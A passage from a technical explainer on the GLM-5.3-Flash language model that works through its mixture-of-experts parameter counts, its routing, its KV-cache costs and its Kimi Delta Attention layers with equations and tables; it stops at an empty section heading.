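# GLM-5.3-Flash: its sparse mixture-of-experts architecture and built-in vision

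## What GLM-5.3-Flash is and how a model of this kind works

GLM-5.3-Flash is a large language model released on 26 August 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. It accepts text, images, video and files, and answers in text. According to Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the model has 320 billion parameters, uses 18 billion of them for each token, and is the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series. "Natively" means that the main training included images and video from the start, whereas many earlier models had vision added to a finished text model. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, is 1,048,576.

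Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash as an open-weight model, publishing its parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The MIT licence lets anyone download, run, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. Z.ai has disclosed that the main training corpus is 30 trillion tokens, but its documentation does not break down what the corpus contains.

According to the model card that Z.ai published with the weights, GLM-5.3-Flash starts from a newly trained base model with a redesigned architecture. It shares a family and a version number with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on a base of 743 billion parameters, but it is not a cut-down copy of that model. *RealCLI* (2026), a paper that tests coding agents, contradicts the model card by describing GLM-5.3-Flash as the lightweight variant of GLM-5.3.

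Before the release, Z.ai ran the model in public for about a week without its name on it. It appeared as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, and on OpenCode, a tool for programming with AI. OpenRouter offered it free and did not disclose the developer, SiliconANGLE reported in *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) that Ox Alpha topped OpenRouter's usage chart on its first day. A Google researcher hinted that it might be a new Gemini model. Many users guessed Zhipu, but others dismissed the guess because they thought Zhipu lacked the computing power for so much traffic. Z.ai says it served all of the traffic on Chinese AI chips. The company then confirmed that the model was its own, as TechNode reported in *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash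 and releases model weights* (2026). The test shows that the system could handle heavy public traffic. It is weaker evidence of the model's quality, since a free model from an undisclosed developer attracts users for other reasons too.

### From text to the next token

A language model repeatedly takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. A program called the tokenizer splits the input into tokens from this list and replaces each one with its number in the list.

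These numbers are only labels, so the model replaces each one with a vector, a row of numbers it can do arithmetic on. Each vector in GLM-5.3-Flash has 4,096 numbers, according to the original model's settings, which the AI hosting company FriendliAI lists on its page for a miniature test copy. The vectors pass through a stack of 45 layers, and each layer changes them in two steps.

The first step is attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector of each token. In "Marta lent Jonas her bicycle and he broke it", attention is how the vector for "it" comes to contain something about the bicycle. The ordinary form works as follows. From the vector of each token *t*, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then scores every token *i* up to and including *t* by multiplying the query of *t* with the key of *i*:

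score(*t*, *i*) = *q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens to weigh, scores of 2 and 0 would become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The result for token *t* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs many such operations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own way of computing queries, keys and values.

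The second step, feed-forward, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. In the first three layers of GLM-5.3-Flash, the vector grows from 4,096 numbers to 12,288 and then shrinks back. The later layers use many small networks instead of one.

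After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Z.ai recommends a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.95, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

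All the matrices in these steps consist of parameters, which are numbers learned in training. During training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The parameters stay fixed after training, so every user's request draws on the same 320 billion numbers, and only the vectors differ.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

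In a text model of this kind, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them. Serving software, which runs the model for its users, keeps these keys and values in memory in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

The cache divides the work on a request into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the hardware can work on thousands of them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Each step needs little arithmetic but has to fetch parameters and cached data from memory, so memory speed tends to be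 the limit.

Users experience the two phases as two different waits. The cloud company DaoCloud set a separate target for each when it installed GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on 24 graphics processors (GPUs). *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) reports the targets as an average of at most 2.5 seconds until the first token and at most 20 milliseconds for each token after that. At those limits, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 22 seconds, about 20 of them in decode. DaoCloud also ran prefill and decode on separate groups of processors so that one user's long prompt would not delay another user's answer. Z.ai does the same for GLM-5.3-Flash and adds a third group for encoding images and video.

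### Why long inputs are costly

Ordinary attention computes one score for the first token of a prompt, two for the second, and so on. A prompt of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 scores for each head in each layer.

| Prompt length in tokens | Scores per head per layer | Entries in the KV cache per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,001,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,048,576 | about 550 billion | 1,048,576 |

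Doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the attention computation. Going from 1,000 tokens to the full context window makes the prompt about a thousand times longer and the attention computation about 1.1 million times larger. The KV cache grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. SiliconANGLE's statement that attention's memory use quadruples when a prompt doubles applies only to software that stores the whole grid of scores at once, which current serving software avoids.

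Proportional growth is still a serious burden. When the context is full, generating each new token would require reading a million cached entries in every layer, and each user's cache takes up memory that other users' requests could use. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), from the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, describes one remedy for the larger GLM-5.3. When GPU memory runs short, vLLM frees space by copying parts of the cache to the computer's main memory.

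GLM-5.3-Flash addresses the problem in its network design by combining two kinds of attention. Most of its layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the same form of linear attention. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says this mechanism, interleaved with some full-attention layers, makes a million-token context practical. The remaining layers of GLM-5.3-Flash use sparse attention, which keeps data about every earlier token but reads only a small selection for each new one. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka calls the result a "super hybrid" because it combines two efficient forms of attention, whereas earlier hybrids paired one efficient form with full attention.

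### The parts in the order a request meets them

1. The chat template writes the conversation, any function descriptions and the chosen reasoning effort into one text, with markers between the parts.
2. The tokenizer cuts this text into tokens.
3. The vision encoder, a separate network of 24 layers, turns images and video frames into visual tokens, vectors that take up places in the context like tokens of text.
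4. The embedding table supplies the starting vector for each token of text.
5. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) carry four parallel streams of data from layer to layer, where most models carry one.
6. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the linear attention in 34 of the 45 layers, condenses earlier text into matrices of fixed size.
7. The indexer, a small scoring network, selects which earlier tokens the other 11 layers read, and Z.ai's IndexPool method shrinks its memory by merging four stored vectors into one.
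8. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reads the selected tokens in those 11 layers, from one short compressed vector for each token.
9. The feed-forward step is a single network in the first three layers and a mixture of experts in the other 42, where a router chooses 8 of 288 small networks for each token and a shared expert always runs as well.
10. The output layer turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
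11. The draft layer proposes several coming tokens at once, and the main model checks them together, which speeds up decode.

Several developers who had to make the model run arrived at the same list. vLLM's guide to running the model, *GLM 5.3 Flash*, gives the same layers, experts and draft layer. The equivalent guide for SGLang, a rival program, is also called *GLM 5.3 Flash* and adds the depth of the vision encoder. The most demanding check came from vcruz305, a developer who converted the published files to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. In *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, vcruz305 had to assign a role to each of 1,412 blocks of parameters in the language model and 348 in the vision encoder. An undisclosed component with its own parameters would have shown up as blocks that fit no known role.

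### Which documents disclose the design

Z.ai explains why it chose the design in the documentation and in a blog post linked from there. The model card, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, gives the licence and points to the programs that can run the model. The configuration file is the best source for exact sizes. It is a list of settings that comes with the weights, and serving software reads it to build the network. The code of that software shows what the settings mean in practice, because it has to carry out the model's operations in the right order, but no single program is a complete guide. Transformers, Hugging Face's library, supports the model from version 5.16.0 but leaves out the draft layer, which vLLM and SGLang both include.

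On the model card, Z.ai asks researchers to cite the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from February, six months before the release of GLM-5.3-Flash. The report is still useful on sparse attention, which GLM-5 already had, and on Z.ai's general approach to training. It does not describe the new model's linear attention or built-in vision, which Z.ai introduced to the series with GLM-5.3-Flash. One Hugging Face user who was collecting test results for the *GLM-5.3-Flash* repository did not use the report because it contains no figures for the new model.

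No report specific to GLM-5.3-Flash appears to have come out by early December 2026. In late November, SGLang's guide still referred readers to the blog post and the February report for training details. Academic papers also cite other documents instead. *Synapse* (2026), a November paper on computer hardware, cites the configuration file, and *RealCLI* cites a Z.ai blog page, although it cites papers for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

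Anyone can check the number of layers or experts in GLM-5.3-Flash against the published files. It is harder to establish whether a particular part makes the model better, because Z.ai's documentation compares whole models and reports no experiment that removes one part and measures how much performance drops.

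## How to count the 320 billion stored and 18 billion active parameters

GLM-5.3-Flash stores 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them, about one in eighteen, to process each token. Both figures can be calculated from a few dimensions in the configuration file. Nearly all of the difference comes from the feed-forward step, which uses a mixture of experts (MoE) in 42 of the 45 layers.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer processes a token

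For each token, an MoE layer uses its shared expert and 8 of its 288 routed experts. If *x* is the token's vector of 4,096 numbers, the layer works as follows.

1. The router holds a row of 4,096 numbers for each routed expert. It multiplies every row with *x*, which gives 288 raw scores.
2. The sigmoid function turns each raw score *z* into a score *s* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1.
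3. The router adds a stored correction, the bias *b*, to each score and selects the eight experts with the highest sums.
4. To set the weights, the router goes back to the scores without the bias. It divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the eight and multiplies the result by 2.5.
5. The eight selected experts process *x*. The layer multiplies each output by its weight, adds up the results and then adds the output of the shared expert.

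Writing *T* for the set of eight selected experts, *E*ᵢ for a routed expert and *S* for the shared one, the output *y* is:

*y* = *S*(*x*) + Σ *g*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*x*), with *g*ᵢ = 2.5 × *s*ᵢ / Σ *s*ⱼ

where both sums run over the experts in *T*.

The table below works through an invented case with four routed experts, of which the router selects two.

| Expert | Score *s* | Bias *b* | *s* + *b* | Selected | Weight *g* |
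|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.75 | yes | 1.45 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.56 | no | – |
| C | 0.58 | +0.02 | 0.60 | yes | 1.05 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | no | – |

Expert B has a higher score than C, but the bias keeps B from being selected. The scores of A and C add up to 1.38, so A's weight is 2.5 × 0.80 / 1.38, or 1.45. The layer's output is the shared expert's output plus 1.45 times A's output and 1.05 times C's. Each of the 42 MoE layers selects its own experts, so a token passes through 336 of the 12,096 routed experts in total.

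Each expert has three matrices, called gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices each turn the 4,096 numbers into 2,048. The expert applies a smooth non-linear function to the gate matrix's result, then multiplies the output, number by number, by the up matrix's result. The down matrix turns the resulting 2,048 numbers back into 4,096.

The steps above are GLM-5's, as demonstrated with eight experts in Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, an interactive teaching page. GLM-5.3-Flash certainly keeps the bias and the shared expert, because tiyuvta's *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4*, which describes a compressed copy of the model, lists both among the published weights. The evidence for the sigmoid and the factor of 2.5 is indirect. The bias method normally goes with sigmoid scores, and tiyuvta's log of thirteen errors in rebuilding the model includes two about the router and shared expert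 but none about the scoring function or the factor. Both can be checked in the configuration file, under `scoring_func` and `routed_scaling_factor`, and neither changes the number of parameters.

Mistakes in this part of the network are easy to miss. tiyuvta's software at first did not recognise the names of the router biases and the shared experts, so it selected some wrong experts and dropped the shared expert from every MoE layer. The model still wrote fluent text, and the developer found the errors only by comparing the results with those of a second, slower implementation.

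### How the load stays even across experts

A router trained without constraints tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router sends them even more tokens, while the rest learn little. Uneven load also slows the hardware, because the experts are usually spread over several processors, and all of them have to wait for the one with the most tokens.

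The training objective of many earlier MoE models included a penalty for uneven load. The penalty evens out the load, but adjusting the parameters to reduce it makes the model somewhat worse at predicting text. GLM-5 uses the bias instead. During training, the software gradually lowers the bias of experts that have received more than their share of tokens and raises the bias of the others. Because the bias affects only which experts are chosen, a chosen expert's weight still reflects how well it matches the token. The biases stay fixed after training.

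GLM-5.3-Flash spreads tokens almost evenly across its experts. In *GLM 5.3 Flash REAP 250B A18B*, OpenMOSE ran 2.1 million tokens of chat and code through the model and recorded which experts processed them. Each expert received about 58,000 tokens on average. All 12,096 experts received some, and only 1.4% received less than a tenth of the average. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even traffic, the layers scored between 0.92 and 0.99.

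### Rebuilding the stored total

One routed expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 2,048 numbers, or 25,165,824 parameters. With 288 of these experts in each of 42 layers, the total is 304.4 billion. The dimensions come from the original settings that FriendliAI lists, and several developers who compressed the model confirm the number of matrices. dabsLabs, in *GLM-5.3-Flash — NVFP4 (experts-only, 4/6-optimal scales)*, counted 36,288 of them, which equals 42 × 288 × 3.

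The other components are small by comparison. The table gives the size of each one and how much of it the model uses to process one token of text.

| Component | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used for one text token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 42 × 288 × 25.17 million | 304.41 | 8.46 |
| Shared experts | 42 × 25.17 million | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Feed-forward networks of the first three layers | 3 × 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
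| Routers | 42 × 288 × 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Linear attention | 34 × about 138 million | 4.68 | 4.68 |
| Sparse attention with indexer | 11 × about 124 million | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Hyper-connections | estimate | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Embedding table | 154,880 × 4,096 | 0.63 | one row |
| Output layer | 154,880 × 4,096 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Draft layer | one MoE layer with additions | 7.43 | – |
| Vision encoder | from file size | 0.56 | – |
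| Total | | 321.31 | 16.74 |

The vocabulary size, 154,880, is the number of rows in both the embedding table and the output layer. Four 4,096 × 8,192 matrices make up most of the parameters in a linear-attention layer.

The draft layer is large because it has 288 routed experts of its own, which account for 7.25 billion of its 7.43 billion parameters. OpenMOSE's figures for a reduced copy of the model that keeps the draft layer whole are 257.9 billion parameters with the layer and 250.5 billion without it, and the difference of 7.4 billion confirms the layer's size. vcruz305 published the vision encoder as a separate file of 1.128 billion bytes, or about 0.56 billion parameters at two bytes each.

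*GLM-5.3-Flash · ROCm/RDNA4 serving overlay & quantization recipe*, a guide to running the model on AMD graphics cards, gives 321,342,220,638 parameters for the published weights, calculated from the dimensions of every block of weights. The table's sum is about 30 million lower, or 0.01%, so it omits no large component.

Two more developers reach the same total in different ways. LibertAI's *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 (weight-only)* counts 311.65 billion parameters in routed experts, including those of the draft layer, and 9.67 billion in everything else. mbehr90's *GLM-5.3-Flash — NVFP4 (routed experts)* starts from the size of Z.ai's standard download, which contains 292.8 GiB of values in FP8, at one byte per value, and 12.9 GiB in BF16, at two bytes per value. A GiB is about 1.074 billion bytes, so the download holds 314.4 billion FP8 values and 6.9 billion BF16 values, or 321.3 billion in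 total.

### Which parameters make up the 18 billion

Every token uses eight routed experts and one shared expert in each of the 42 MoE layers. At 25.17 million parameters per expert, that makes 9 × 25.17 million × 42, or 9.5 billion parameters. Attention adds 6.1 billion, and the output layer, the first three feed-forward networks and the small items bring the total to 16.7 billion.

Z.ai gives a figure of 18 billion active parameters but does not publish its calculation. Its figure probably differs from the strict count because it includes more parameters as active. The strict count leaves out the embedding table because the model looks up only one row for each token, but developers often count the whole table, which raises the total to 17.4 billion. Adding the part of the draft layer that one token uses, about 0.4 billion, gives 17.8 billion. Adding the vision encoder instead gives 17.9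 billion, and adding both gives 18.3 billion, so all three totals round to 18 billion.

*GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF* reports a test in which llama.cpp, a program that runs models on personal computers, labels the model "A17B", for 17 billion active parameters. That figure fits the count for text alone, so someone estimating the speed of text generation should use about 17 billion and add the draft layer only if the software runs it.

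Routed experts in the main layers make up 95% of all parameters but only about half of those active for each token. Attention makes up less than 2% of the total but more than a third of the active parameters. Any attempt to make the model faster therefore has to address attention as well as the experts, even before accounting for context length.

### Why some reports give 300 billion

Several news outlets, including Global Times and LatePost, put the total at 300 billion. TechNode gave 320 billion, the same figure as Z.ai. The 300 billion figure must be loose rounding. The routed experts of the main layers alone have 304.4 billion parameters, so leaving out the vision encoder or the draft layer could not bring the total down to 300 billion. Z.ai's 320 billion is also rounded, but it is only 0.4% below the exact count.

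Other totals in circulation are correct but cover different things.

| Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 300 billion | Everything, rounded to one digit |
| 320 billion | Everything, rounded to two digits |
| 321.3 billion | Everything in the published files |
| 313.9 billion | Everything except the draft layer |
| 313.3 billion | The language model without the draft layer and vision encoder |

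The count of 313.9 billion is for the model as loaded by the Transformers library, which leaves out the draft layer. In the test mentioned above, llama.cpp reports 313.33 billion, which almost exactly matches the table's sum for the language model without the two extras.

Hugging Face displays "165B params" for LibertAI's compressed copy, though no parameters are missing. LibertAI stores each expert parameter in four bits, so two fit in a byte, and the site appears to count each byte as one parameter. Counted that way, the 311.65 billion expert parameters become about 155.8 billion, and the other 9.67 billion bring the total to 165.5 billion.

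### What sparsity saves

Using only some of the experts for each token mainly saves arithmetic. Each matrix parameter used for a token requires one multiplication and one addition, so 16.7 billion parameters require about 33 billion operations per token. If all 288 routed experts in each layer processed every token, the network would need about 625 billion, nearly nineteen times as many. The saving applies both when the model processes a prompt and when it generates an answer. These counts exclude the work of computing attention scores, which depends on the length of the context.

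Sparsity can also reduce how much data the hardware fetches from memory, which usually limits decoding speed. For a single user, the processor needs to fetch only the parameters that the current token uses. In Z.ai's standard format, these take up about 22 GB, compared with 328 GB for the whole model.

With many users this second saving shrinks, because their tokens need different experts. If the router spread tokens evenly and at random, a batch of *B* tokens would need the following share of the experts in a layer:

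1 − (1 − 8/288)ᴮ

| Tokens processed together | Routed experts needed in each layer | Share of the 288 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% |
| 8 | 58 | 20% |
| 32 | 171 | 59% |
| 128 | 280 | 97% |

Real batches probably need somewhat fewer experts, since tokens from similar texts tend to use the same ones. A busy server still reads most of the model at each step. This is practical because each read serves many users, and the server keeps the full saving in arithmetic.

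How much of that saving turns into speed depends on the software. The hardware has to sort the tokens by expert, send them to the processors that hold those experts and collect the results. vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash* describes an option that runs the routed and shared experts in one combined operation. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, this option produced 22% to 44% more output per second than the default method, with the same number of active parameters.

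### What sparsity does not save

All the experts must be available because the next token may need any of them. The memory needed for the weights therefore depends on all 321 billion stored parameters, not just the 18 billion active ones. According to vLLM, the weights take up about 306 GiB in FP8 and roughly twice that in BF16, not counting memory for the conversation itself.

A model with 18 billion parameters in total would fit on one large graphics processor, but the developer mbehr90 found that GLM-5.3-Flash in its standard format does not fit on four with 80 GB each. To run it on those four, mbehr90 had to keep some of the weights in the computer's main memory, and a test of school mathematics problems then took 637 seconds. A copy with four-bit experts fit on the four processors and finished the test in 73 seconds.

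Keeping experts in main memory is more practical when only one person uses the model. tiyuvta ran a four-bit copy of 190.7 GB on a single 96 GB card. The card held attention, the other parts used for every token, and recently used experts, while the software fetched the remaining experts as the router selected them. This setup generated 20.3 tokens per second. Each token took 49 milliseconds, of which about 33 were spent processing data already on the card and most of the rest fetching experts. *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF* reports 11.55 tokens per second on a much cheaper machine, with a 24 GB card and 64 GB of main memory, but for a copy compressed to about two bits per value.

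Another way to save memory is to delete experts. OpenMOSE removed 60 of the 288 experts in each layer with a variant of REAP, a method from the chip company Cerebras. REAP runs sample texts through the model and rates each expert by the size of its output multiplied by the router's weight, averaged over the tokens it processed. It then deletes the experts with the lowest ratings, without retraining. The download shrank from 328 GB to 265 GB. The active parameter count stayed the same because the router still selects eight experts for each token.

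OpenMOSE's earlier attempts show that the experts are not interchangeable, even though they all handle a similar amount of work. When the developer rated them on chat alone and kept 224, the model lost most of its ability to program. When the developer rated them on code alone and kept 208, the model could still program but could no longer respond in Japanese. For the final version, the developer therefore rated the experts on chat and code separately and removed only those that ranked low on both.

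Even this version differs noticeably from the original. On about 130,000 tokens of text not used in the ratings, the two models gave the same top prediction for the next token 86% of the time. The reduced model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 2.8% higher. OpenMOSE judged the effects on programming and Japanese by trying the models out and has published no standard test results, so it is uncertain how much worse the reduced model is in practice. Still, the measurements suggest that few of GLM-5.3-Flash's experts can be removed without noticeably changing its predictions.

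### Why 18 billion

A developer can set the stored and active totals separately. Adding experts to each layer gives the model more capacity to store knowledge and specialised skills, but it also needs more memory. Raising the number of active parameters increases the computation done on each token, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

According to Z.ai's documentation, the company designed GLM-5.3-Flash to be very cheap to run. The model has little more than half the active parameters and layers of GLM-4.5, which uses 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters. The active share has fallen from 9.0% to 5.6%, close to the 5.4% of GLM-5, a model more than twice the size that uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters.

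Z.ai had another reason to keep the active count low, because the Chinese chips it uses to serve the model have limited memory capacity and speed. Having fewer active parameters reduces how much data the chips must read from memory, at least for small batches, but doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the model.

Each expert the router selects per layer adds 1.06 billion active parameters across the model. Selecting fewer experts would lower the active count, but only to a limit.

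| Routed experts selected in each layer | Parameters used for one text token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 billion |
| 4 | 12.5 billion |
| 8 (the actual design) | 16.7 billion |
| 16 | 25.2 billion |

Some prospective users wanted 9 billion active parameters or fewer, so that the model would run well on home computers. In this design, that limit would allow less than one routed expert per layer. As well as using fewer experts, Z.ai would have had to shrink attention or remove layers, which would have reduced capacity in the parts of the model that process every token. Users also can't simply lower the number of routed experts per token from eight to four in the finished model. Z.ai trained the experts to work in groups of eight, so the outputs would change in ways that Z.ai never corrected in training.

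It is harder to tell whether 18 billion is the best choice. Z.ai reports that the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, beats GLM-4.5's base model overall and is competitive with GLM-5's on most tests. It has far fewer active parameters than either. But Z.ai also changed the attention design and the training data. The new corpus has 30 trillion tokens, compared with 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, according to the model card for *GLM-5*. To isolate the effect of the active count, Z.ai would have to train otherwise identical models with, say, 12, 18 and 25 billion active parameters, and it has published no such comparison.

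## How the linear-attention layers summarise earlier text

Ordinary attention takes more computation for each new token as a conversation grows. In GLM-5.3-Flash, 34 of the 45 layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text, so the millionth token takes no more computation in these layers than the thousandth.

The layers repeat in cycles of four, with three KDA layers followed by one sparse-attention layer. FriendliAI's miniature copy contains one such cycle. Eleven cycles make 44 layers, 33 of them KDA, so the 34th KDA layer in Raschka's count must be the last layer in the stack. The weights also support a count of 34. When vcruz305 compressed the model, 68 blocks of KDA weights had rows of 128 numbers, which did not fit the compression format's groups of 256. Each KDA layer has two such blocks, so 68 blocks make 34 layers.

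*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced KDA and combined it with full attention at the same 3-to-1 ratio, in a 48-billion-parameter Moonshot AI model. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also puts three linear layers before each full-attention layer. Qwen3.5's linear layers use Gated DeltaNet, which KDA developed from. The ratio is therefore well tried, but Z.ai uses sparse attention instead of full attention in every fourth layer.

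### From a growing list to a fixed matrix

Ordinary attention has to keep every earlier key because softmax turns the scores for all of them into weights together. Linear attention leaves out softmax. The output *o* for token *t* is then a plain sum, in which each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query:

*o*ₜ = Σ (*k*ᵢ · *q*ₜ) *v*ᵢ

Since the sum contains only multiplications and additions, the layer can do them in a different order. It can combine each key with its value first, add the results up in a matrix *S*, and bring in the query at the end:

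*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

*o*ₜ = *S*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ

The term *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ is a table of the products of each number in the key with each number in the value. The layer adds each token's table to the matrix *S*, called the state, and can then discard that token's key and value. The state stays the same size however many tables the layer adds.

The state works like a lookup table. If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of the keys returns exactly the value stored with it. But this simple version can only add to the state. If a program sets the variable `x` to one value and later to another, the state stores both under the same key, and a query for `x` returns their sum. Over a long text, these old values accumulate and interfere with each other.

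### The delta rule and separate forgetting rates

The delta rule deals with the repeated key. The layer looks up what the state already holds under the new key and writes only the difference from the new value:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ*k*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁ᵀ*k*ₜ)ᵀ

The number βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference the layer writes. At 1 the new value replaces the old one, and at 0 the state doesn't change. This update is one step of gradient descent, the method that also trains the model's parameters. It reduces half the squared distance between the stored value and the new one, with βₜ as the step size. The state therefore changes while the model processes a prompt, although the parameters are fixed.

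The delta rule on its own leaves an entry in place until a token with a similar key arrives. Gated DeltaNet therefore also multiplies the whole state by a number between 0 and 1 at each token, so that old entries fade. That single number is crude, because a lasting fact and a passing detail in the same state fade at the same speed. KDA gives each channel of the key, and so each row of the state, a rate of its own:

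*S*ₜ = (*I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) *S*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ*k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

*o*ₜ = *S*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ

| Symbol | Meaning | Size per head in GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₜ | KDA state after token *t* | 128 × 128 |
| *k*ₜ, *v*ₜ | Key and value of token *t* | 128 numbers each |
| *q*ₜ | Query of token *t*, which reads the state | 128 numbers |
| αₜ | Forgetting rates from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps a row whole | 128 numbers |
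| Diag(αₜ) | Matrix that multiplies each row of the state by its own rate | 128 × 128 |
| βₜ | Writing strength, from 0 to 1 | 1 number |
| *I* | Identity matrix, which changes nothing it multiplies | 128 × 128 |
| *o*ₜ | Output for token *t* | 128 numbers |

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) splits the update into four operations, which are easier to follow than the compact equation. The layer decays the state, looks up the value stored under the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes the correction. The table below shows these steps for a 2 × 2 state and a program that sets `x`, then `y`, then `x` again. The numbers are invented, and the state starts at zero.

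| | Set `x` | Set `y` | Set `x` again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key *k* | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| New value *v* | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (1, 4) |
| Forgetting rates α | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Writing strength β | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rows of the state after decay | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (5, 0) and (0, 0) | (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) |
| Value found under the key | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Difference from the new value | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (−4, 4) |
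| Rows of the new state | (5, 0) and (0, 0) | (5, 0) and (0, 5) | (2, 3) and (0, 2.5) |

In the third step the layer adds three quarters of (−4, 4) to the first row. A query for `x`, (1, 0), now returns (2, 3), which is three quarters of the way from the old value to the new one. Plain linear attention would return (6, 4), the sum of the old and new values. The entry for `y` has halved because the second forgetting rate was 0.5, while the first row did not decay. Gated DeltaNet has a single forgetting rate, so both rows would have had to decay by the same factor.

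### What the dimensions do in this model

Each KDA layer in GLM-5.3-Flash has 64 heads, each with its own state. Three matrices turn a token's 4,096 numbers into a query, a key and a value of 8,192 numbers each, or 128 per head. A fourth matrix turns the heads' combined output back into 4,096 numbers.

The queries, keys and values pass through a convolution of width 4 before they reach the state. In each channel, the convolution computes a weighted sum of the numbers for the current token and the three before it. A key can therefore reflect a short phrase or a word split into several tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the layer then applies a non-linear function and scales each query and key to length 1. This scaling keeps the update stable, because a correction cannot overshoot the new value when the key has length 1 and β is at most 1.

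The layer computes the forgetting rates from the token, through a narrow intermediate step of 128 numbers. A learned setting gives every row a default speed, as codepointer explains for Kimi K3 in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and the token's content then adjusts it. Small differences in the rate greatly change how long a row keeps its contents. If the rate stays at 0.5, a row loses 99.9% of its contents within ten tokens, while at 0.999 it still has 37% after a thousand. For half of an entry to survive a full context window, the rate would have to average about 0.9999993.

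Each head's 128 × 128 state holds 16,384 numbers. With 64 heads in each of 34 layers, the whole KDA state holds 35.7 million numbers, however long the text is. Ordinary attention with the same heads would need that much space to store the keys and values of only 64 tokens.

KDA also supplies word order. The sparse-attention layers in GLM-5.3-Flash have no position encoding, the usual way to mark a token's place in the text, since FriendliAI lists a size of zero for that part of their queries and keys. Kimi Linear's full-attention layers lack it too. Zhang and colleagues argue that KDA can provide this information instead because an entry's decay depends on how many tokens have followed it. In their comparison, adding position encoding to the full-attention layers made little difference on short texts but lowered the average score on long ones from 54.5 to 51.8.

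KDA's software splits a prompt into chunks, because applying the update equation one token at a time would waste the hardware's ability to work in parallel. It computes the effects of tokens on each other within a chunk as a few matrix multiplications, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. By the formulas that Zhang and colleagues give, with chunks of 64 tokens, one head needs about 127,000 operations per token, whatever the prompt's length. For each token it processes, a full-attention head of the same size needs 256 operations per token in the prompt, or about 268 million at the full context window. The operation counts are equal at roughly 500 tokens, but the gain in actual speed starts at longer prompts, of about 8,000 tokens according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), which cites earlier studies.

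### The Kimi Linear experiments

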